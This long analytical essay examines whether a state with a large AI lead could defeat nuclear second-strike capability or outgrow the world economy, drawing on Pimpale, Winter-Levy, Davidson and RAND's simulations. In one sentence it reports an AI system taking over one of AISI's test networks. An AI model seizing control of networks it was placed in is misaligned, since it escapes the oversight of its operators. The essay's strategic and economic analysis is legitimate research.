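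Mobile launchers are an easier target for AI, although they hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China has paraded its launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model. An attacker also doesn't need an exact position, because it can bombard the whole area a launcher could have reached.

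A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and can go in any direction could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres half an hour after its last sighting. After ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres, so faster analysis would let the attacker use far fewer warheads. But by Pimpale's figures, a fast submarine-launched missile takes about ten minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres. Even an attacker that knows exactly where the launcher is when it fires the missile therefore has a large area to hit, unless the warhead can steer toward a moving target. If the launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker must cover four times the area.

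Other countermeasures are equally simple. Thomas MacDonald, whose work Lalwani cites, lists netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites themselves. A follower doesn't need advanced AI for any of these.

The need to bombard large areas also weakens Pimpale's argument about the nuclear taboo. He expects very accurate missiles with small warheads to reduce first-strike deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a toll he thinks leaders might accept. Accuracy would help against silos, whose positions are known, but an attacker targeting trucks would need to track each one until impact or go back to large warheads.

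In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines tiny drones sabotaging nuclear forces. There is a modest precedent. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed strategic bombers, in some cases with a drone that cost about $500, according to an analyst quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. But the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields, and Russia still had its missile silos, truck-mounted missiles and submarines after the attack.

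### How complete a first strike has to be

Suppose the follower has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99.9 percent, the chance that none survives rises to about 82 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one launcher in 20,000. A surviving submarine would also matter more than a surviving truck, since a truck may carry one missile and a submarine, by Winter-Levy's figure, can carry as many as 200 warheads.

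In reality the attacks would not be independent, because one flaw in the follower's radio procedures might expose every truck, or one good type of decoy might protect them all. In the extreme case, the attacker's method has a 99 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 1 percent chance of finding none. On average two launchers still survive, but the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13 percent to 99 percent. If the method fails, all 200 survive. Correlation favours an attacker willing to risk total failure on one breakthrough. It also gives the follower a good reason to keep silos, trucks and submarines, since one discovery is unlikely to expose all three.

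The attacker also has to trust its estimated odds. Suppose an AI system calculates a 99.9 percent chance for each launcher, but the president thinks there is one chance in five that the follower has fooled the system or hidden extra launchers. The president's estimated chance of complete success drops from 82 percent to about 65 percent. Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real targets, so the doubt would remain until the missiles landed. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty would accept this without question. A follower can therefore deter an attack even if all its weapons are vulnerable. But deterrence could also fail against a follower with an intact second-strike capability, if the president trusted a mistaken system and attacked.

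How much retaliation a government would accept is a political question. Many academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is nearly worthless. China has about 600 warheads, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), so 60 would survive such a strike. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If so, AI could be valuable to an attacker well before it made a perfect first strike possible.

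### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker could instead try to cut the follower's leaders off from their weapons. The American network for commanding nuclear forces includes satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in it, and Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would help little against these bunkers, because the attacker's difficulty is destroying them, not finding them.

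Hacking is the more plausible route, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest to assess. Rodriguez recorded the 80,000 Hours interview with him in November 2025, some months before AISI first reported that an AI had taken over one of its test networks. There is therefore more reason to worry now than when he spoke.

Winter-Levy's reasons for doubt still apply. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected, and they use varied software, several radio frequencies and some non-digital equipment. An attacker would need to stay inside them for a long time, and a follower that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its code on the real network, and a replica would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Pimpale, who is more worried about AI than Winter-Levy, also thinks an attacker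 is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but could use AI to confuse or delay them.

The Pentagon is also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, according to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

Even cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that can pass launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Disrupting command is therefore most useful for gaining minutes or hours, during which the attacker would still have to find the remaining weapons.

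### Shooting down what is left

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defence has to detect it, predict its path and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. The follower can add cheap decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. AI might get better at telling decoys from warheads, but it would need data on real decoys, and the follower can hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

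Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half of these weapons were slow drones. If 1 percent of 300 nuclear warheads got through, they could destroy three cities.

Missile defence is more useful after a first strike, when it has fewer missiles to stop. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 200 launchers, and its defences then stop 90 percent of the warheads fired by the survivors. If each launcher fires one warhead and all failures are independent, the chance that nothing gets through is about 82 percent, compared with 13 percent without the defence. If each surviving missile releases ten warheads before the defences can hit it, the chance falls to about 27 percent. An attacker would therefore want to intercept missiles in the first minutes of flight, while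 the warheads are still together.

Hitting missiles that early requires interceptors in orbit, most of which are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. The same interceptors could stop missiles launched elsewhere at other times, but the follower can overwhelm them by firing many missiles at once from a small area.

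Pimpale thinks that AI could make such a system affordable. He argues that cost rather than physics has protected nuclear arsenals so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. An interceptor costing $100,000 would reverse this, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the follower could still add decoys.

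Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold cost reduction is also incomplete. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and launching the rockets. If AI eliminated every cost except production and launch, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that they could, because suppliers' prices also include research and paperwork. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes a large reduction plausible for some components, but it doesn't show that a whole missile defence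 would become ten times cheaper.

A perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a port. A desperate state could also smuggle weapons into the leading state's territory in advance.

### Where the forecasts disagree

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, states will take extreme risks to preserve it, which endangers everyone no matter who wins. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which will happen. They suggest that nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant to AI because the technology is old, the weapons are scattered and nobody can hack them over a network,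 but that AI might be able to hack the systems that send launch orders.

| Source | Would a large AI lead defeat deterrence? | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Seems likely, given a lead of about two years | Superintelligence finds hidden weapons and robot factories mass-produce interceptors |
| Pimpale | It could by the mid-2030s | AI makes military hardware far cheaper for the leader only |
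| Goldstein and Salib | Uncertain | Whether simple, scattered weapons and further hardening are enough |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Probably not, unless progress is very fast | Followers adapt about as quickly as the threat grows |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Probably not against China, but eventually against states without AI of their own | The follower uses the time that deterrence buys to improve its forces |

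Aschenbrenner gives the least support for his answer, since he names ways to defeat deterrence without estimating how many weapons each would miss. Pimpale's argument is more useful because readers can check its cost assumptions. His conclusion also requires the follower's costs to stay high while the leader's fall. This is doubtful if the follower is China, whose best models have usually trailed America's by less than a year, and more plausible if it is a state without an AI industry.

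### Whether the follower has time to respond

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military threat with how fast the follower adapts. If the threat grows faster, even briefly, the leader has a window to strike. How much warning the follower gets depends on how the leader tries to defeat its deterrent. The follower would notice thousands of new satellites, drones or interceptors and could respond while the leader was still building them. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, will take three years, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate generous.

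A country could develop software that finds more information in its existing intelligence data without outsiders noticing. But such software can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up, so it would threaten missile trucks more than submarines. A sudden breakthrough would therefore expose China, which keeps most of its warheads on land, more than Britain, which relies entirely on submarines. This is probably the most dangerous case for deterrence, although the country with the AI lead would still have to destroy China's silos before the missiles in them could launch.

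History suggests that a country that is behind can have time to strengthen its deterrent, although the technology changed slowly in the past. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that in 2006 two leading scholars warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. The United States did not attack, and China had time to expand its arsenal, which is on course to reach about 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Pimpale thinks a first strike might become realistic by the mid-2030s. An attack then that destroyed 99 percent of China's warheads would leave about 15, compared with six today. The United States and Russia are also upgrading their arsenals, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

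AI could also help the follower hide. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that it may become a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed or fool the programs that look for launchers. The Modern War Institute expects advantages in this contest to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time. That uncertainty could discourage a first strike, but it could also drive both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

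Pimpale doubts that the follower can keep expanding its arsenal if each new silo costs more to build than the leader pays to defeat it. The follower could instead sabotage the leader's AI or seek a treaty, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to sign one. His objection applies less to cheap measures such as netting, decoys and faster trucks. Still, a follower with no AI industry might run out of ways to adapt if the leader's technology kept improving for decades.

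The most extreme measures need no advanced technology. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened state could spread launch authority among more people or build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone regularly tells it not to. It could even threaten to detonate a large stockpile on its own soil, risking a nuclear winter that missile defence could not prevent. They call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous because of the added risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A follower can probably preserve deterrence against a leader that needs years to build its attack, but doing so could make the world much less safe.

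### Coercion while deterrence holds

Nuclear weapons deter only attacks on things a state would credibly risk nuclear war to protect. Goldstein and Salib note that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and that the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win such wars. A state far ahead in AI could therefore win many of them. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

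Nuclear states may tolerate more aggression than they claim. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers. A state leading in AI might conclude that it could weaken a rival in small steps, none serious enough for the rival to start a nuclear war over. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how such a state could build overwhelming forces around Taiwan, persuade Chinese elites that a war there was unwinnable, and damage Chinese industry through deniable attacks.

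Nobody knows in advance which step will be too much. A government might tolerate serious losses and then react violently to a minor insult. AI might help the leading state predict or manipulate such reactions, but the lagging state's government could use its own AI to check the information it received. Winter-Levy considers the record of sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda against nuclear-armed states very mixed at best. Such coercion is much more likely to work when the dispute is over distant territory than when a government's survival is at stake.

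A partial first-strike capability could still shift the bargaining. If the leader could credibly reduce retaliation from 300 warheads to five, its threats might look more serious even if it never intended to attack. The follower could respond by making its own threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes on NATO countries that intervene. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system was to carry it out. We can't infer from survey answers how a cabinet would behave in a real crisis. But a government that has fallen far behind in AI may be tempted to automate its threats to make them more credible, even though a false alarm could then start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

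## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country far ahead in AI might come to dominate without threatening anyone, by growing until its economy dwarfed every other. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

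### How accelerating growth enlarges a lead

If one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another and both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger will still be 1.5 times as large a century later. The same is true if both grow by 30 percent. Fast growth enlarges a lead only if the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one.

Davidson thinks AGI could make this happen. At present a country can build more machines but not more workers, so extra machines eventually have nobody to run them. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. He illustrates the result with this equation:

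*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so it doubles when the economy doubles in size. The table uses *k* = 0.02 and starting outputs of 1.5 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
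|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3% | 1 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 1.67 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 30% | 2.5 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 150 | 300% | 2.94 | 5.9% | 51 |

Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few years. The leader's output would become infinite four months after year 33, so real growth has to leave this path at some point. If the growth rate levelled off at 30 percent for both countries, the leader would end up about 150 times as large as the follower, and the ratio would then stay constant. If output itself reached a ceiling, the follower would eventually catch up. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He finds it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks at the limits of technology.

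The equation also makes growth depend on a country's own size, which is not how today's economies grow. Switzerland's economy is roughly a thirtieth the size of America's, but it doesn't grow a thirtieth as fast, because Swiss firms can sell to Americans and use American inventions.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

When countries trade freely, their ability to outgrow the rest of the world depends on the size of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

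He thinks the United States could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The estimate works only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain also started from a very small share, took generations to raise it, and without its colonies never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

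But no country makes everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, leaving the leader with the same share of world output as before. He thinks a leader might accept this because it would soon recover. He also thinks it might win a favourable trade deal just by threatening to stop trading. The leader could also cut trade gradually, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall.

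The recovery would be quick only if growth was already explosive. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would need about four years to make up the loss, and one that doubled every year would need about 19 months. To keep its share of world output, the leader would also have to lose no larger a proportion of its economy than everyone else. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it while everyone else lost half, the two would end up the same size. A leader in AI software that depends on foreign chip factories could easily lose more than its rivals.

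### Copying and selling abroad

Davidson finds the spread of technology between countries the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. A lagging country could do the same with AI-designed products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart to learn how it works.

The leading country's own companies would help spread the technology. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, for example by having an AI teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies wanted the contract, the German manufacturer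 might keep most of the profit, but an AI company with a monopoly could keep most of it.

To prevent this, Washington would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, at the risk of losing customers to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and would conflict with many Americans' belief in freedom and prosperity. He describes two ways it might happen. A small group could seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries had no access to advanced AI.

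Kokotajlo's point about slow leaks applies to products too, since a country without good AI might take a year to copy a robot that would be obsolete within months. China, which has its own AI, could probably copy it faster.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together. If 51 people out of 100 can trade among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. He answers that a shared ideology such as democracy could keep a bloc united, and that a single government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

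He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. Blocking diffusion also conflicts with keeping allies. The United States would probably need allies to have more than half of world output, and it would have to share its technology to keep them, but the technology could leak from any of them. Even if the plan worked, the dominant power would be a coalition, and the United States would have to keep bargaining with its members.

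Davidson calculates how fast a single company's physical capital would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's. He imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He later added that by the end of a software intelligence explosion the company would have better AI than it had soon after AGI, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

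### Resources in space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals. Davidson estimates that using all of the sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion, if raw materials didn't run short.

Expanding into space would not necessarily make an economy dominant if it wasn't already. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the solar system, especially if its rivals understood what was at stake and launched their own missions. Its share would rise only if being first let it claim much more than that, for instance by occupying the best sites and keeping others away. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves the question open.

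His stronger point is that space could make a temporary lead last. A leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. But if it had claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, they could match its technology but not its resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, though a state this powerful might ignore it. A more practical obstacle is that rivals would see the launches and could attack the equipment while there was still little of it.

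### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model of decisive economic advantage to find out when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. He divides the world into a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (Δ*x*), in how widely they use it (Δ*z*) and in the hardware to run it (Δ*h*). While hardware is plentiful and after the initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change as follows:

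dΔ*x*/d*t* = λ*x*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*

dΔ*z*/d*t* = *ρ*Δ*x* + λ*z*Δ*z*

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. It is negative if the follower tends to catch up, for example by copying. At λ*x* = −0.14, a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. *β* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it and learning from the results, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI widen its use.

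Even if both λs are negative, the gaps widen when *βρ* > λ*x*λ*z*. The left side is the strength of the loop between use and learning, and the right side is the strength of catching up. For example, if both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though neither gap would widen by itself. A leader can therefore extend its lead without an intelligence explosion, which in this model means a positive λ*x*.

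A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity weakens this loop by limiting how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that and earn still more. RAND calls this a "moat", because the poorer follower can't afford to build as much. If investors are slow to respond to new opportunities, this mainly delays the widening of the income gap, and can't prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

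### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three months to two years and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the gaps tended to close and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

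| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 24 | 46 | 39 |
| 6 months | 20 | 22 | 53 | 45 |
| 12 months | 21 | 20 | 57 | 46 |
| 24 months | 22 | 20 | 62 | 58 |

In the remaining runs, the gaps were widening but had not reached that size. By year 20, the leader in those runs was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower. A longer head start made little difference to whether the gaps closed, but it made extreme outcomes more common.

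If two countries start with equal economies, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to become 100 times as large. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included an intelligence-explosion term and took about ten years on average. Another 80 did so more slowly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the loop between use and learning alone. That loop usually runs into a hardware shortage as the use of AI spreads, after which reinvestment drives the divergence.

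### Why these percentages are not probabilities

The shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λ*x* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs have an explosion term by construction. The upper limit is a rough guess. He assumed that automated research would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for overall technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after copying. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2.

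About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ*x*, and 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. A rough reweighting of these results, which holds only within this model, suggests that someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an explosion term should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent across all the runs.

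Sytsma drew values of *β* and *ρ* uniformly between 0 and 1 because there is no historical evidence on either. If both λs are in the middle of their negative ranges, about 85 percent of these draws meet the condition for gaps to widen even without an explosion, at least until hardware runs short.

The model is better at showing which feedbacks can make a lead grow than at predicting how large the lead will become. It measures gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the two blocs is squared. If a leader's technology starts 65 percent ahead and its lead reinforces itself at a rate of 0.25 a year, halfway up the positive range, then after 20 years its technology would be about 10³² times as good as the follower's, which is absurd. RAND acknowledges that the gaps might end up very large but finite if followers copied more as they fell further behind.

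Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and does the work of between one and 16 people. He tested a version in which people remain partly necessary and found that a decisive advantage was still possible, but that extra AI added less while people did much of the work. He assumes that AI is reliable, and his model leaves out trade in goods and alliance formation. In the model, the follower never starts with an advantage in hardware or in using AI, although China's strategy is largely to use AI widely.

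### How much a late response would help

Sytsma then tested two responses the follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" is an attempt to deprive the leader of advanced chips, supplies and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" would limit the leader's sales in third countries through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

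| Response | Strength | With an explosion term | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

If the leader's AI was already improving itself, even strong denial that failed to prevent the 100-fold gap delayed it by only about 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented at most about a quarter of these gaps. The follower had much better chances without an explosion, though the percentages for those cases come from only about 80 runs.

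The simulations don't show how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would carry out strong denial. That country would need to supply something the leader couldn't easily replace. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, might have this leverage early on, but a leader with good AI and plenty of money would look for substitutes.

### Whether growth could become explosive

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares widely different growth scenarios. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, while Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Whether premise 5 is realistic depends largely on which estimate is closer to correct. The next table assumes that the United States starts with a quarter of world output, that the rest of the world grows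 by 3 percent a year, and that U.S. technology does not spread to other countries.

| American growth rate | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 227 | About 1,200 |
| 7% | 29 | 149 |
| 30% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 9 |

Those who expect explosive growth argue that if AI can do both production and research, extra capital and new ideas will reinforce each other. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also say regulation, physical limits and alignment problems might prevent it.

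The most important counterargument is that the bottlenecks described earlier for AI research also exist in the rest of the economy, where economists call them "weak links". If AI did four-fifths of the work of building a house, but people still had to do the rest at the old pace, the same workforce could build at most five times as many houses. A fivefold increase spread over 20 years is growth of about 8 percent a year, and that growth ends once the increase is complete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The paper adds that checking the AI's work may be the last weak link, since people might have to oversee the final 1 percent even if AI did the other 99.

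A bottleneck can also disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the building example, robots that could do the remaining fifth of the work would remove the limit. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon AI could do the last, hardest tasks, including physical ones.

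*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) replies that economic statistics could understate growth in industrial capacity. As robots make goods cheaper, people may spend more of their income on services that improve slowly, such as care by other people, which would hold down measured growth. The number of factories, power stations and machines could still multiply quickly. A state competing for power would care more about these than about total output, so modest growth in gross domestic product (GDP) would not rule out a large industrial lead. Before the state had enough robots, AI could also design the factories and direct the human workers building them.

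Acemoglu's low estimate doesn't settle the question either, because he deliberately looked only ten years ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he was sceptical of any longer forecast of AI's effect on research. His estimate is therefore strong evidence against an economic takeover in the next few years, but only weak evidence about what AGI would do later.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and robots could work in almost any home or factory. Even in that scenario, their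 median forecast was growth of 3.5 percent, and their 80 percent range for 2050 was 1 to 7 percent.

The economists' reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, include the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades that passed before electrification and personal computers clearly raised productivity. Several also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about $120 billion a year in federal spending. Economists expected it to add only 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030, about as much as a worker retraining programme.

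These forecasts are strong evidence against treating economic dominance as the expected result of AGI. But the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it looks, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers, and sustained growth of 2 percent a year was also unprecedented before the industrial revolution. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better AI alone may not end the disagreement.

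Sytsma's earlier RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), falls between the two camps. Sytsma compared an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them in both production and research. Replacement added 3.8 percentage points of growth a year on average up to 2045, and 2.6 in the median simulation. If the leader gained the median amount and the follower did not, the leader's economy would grow by about two-thirds relative to the follower's over 20 years. That would be a large advantage, but far short of a 100-fold gap. Growth did explode in a minority of simulations. Where AI made up 90 percent or more of the research workforce, the difference in annual growth reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045.

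### Productivity and adoption so far

By March 2026, AI had not visibly changed the growth of any large economy. Karger and colleagues review studies that find productivity gains within firms, but say that AI's effect on the whole economy is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The job market shows some signs that AI is replacing labour. One American study found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may explain it. Wages in the most exposed American sectors have not fallen, and the overall mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable. If AI were replacing labour on the scale that RAND's model assumes, much larger changes would be visible. Early studies can't show what more capable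 systems will do, but they suggest that the loop from output to more labour has barely started.

Investment is also far below wartime levels. In the third quarter of 2025, companies worldwide were spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, or roughly 0.4 percent of world output. RAND's simulations allowed for spending of up to 10 percent. Companies may adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors, because they can rent it over the internet without rebuilding a factory. But this advantage mainly applies to work people do at a computer, and outgrowing the rest of the world would also require enormous numbers of machines.

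China produces nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with about 17 percent for the United States, and it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If both countries had similar AI, China could use it in many more factories. Davidson accepts that if China led in AI, it might be the country that comes to produce more than half of world output, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

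## What would make an advantage permanent

A country with an economic or military lead over all the others would lose it once they caught up, unless it used the lead to stop them. Its government would need to be willing to coerce every state that might build comparable AI, and it would need a way of stopping them that kept working for decades. Its regime would also have to survive that long without changing its aims.

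A leading state may not be willing to use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up. In 1946, during its nuclear monopoly, the United States proposed that an international authority should control the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war to make Moscow agree. President Truman did not, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But a war would have been long and bloody, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that a state with superintelligence, by contrast, might disarm other powers without bloodshed, or get them to do what it wanted without using force at all. Forethought calls this speculative, but if it is right, Truman's restraint is weak evidence of what a future leader would do.

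The will to enforce an advantage can also fade after a victory. After defeating Germany, the Allies banned it in 1919 from having tanks or military aircraft. Germany secretly trained crews in the Soviet Union, the Allied inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler announced in 1935 that he was rearming. Britain and France let him because they did not want another war.

### Two leaders with five years each

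One leader might dominate for five years before a rival matches it, while another might bar all its rivals from advanced AI within those five years.

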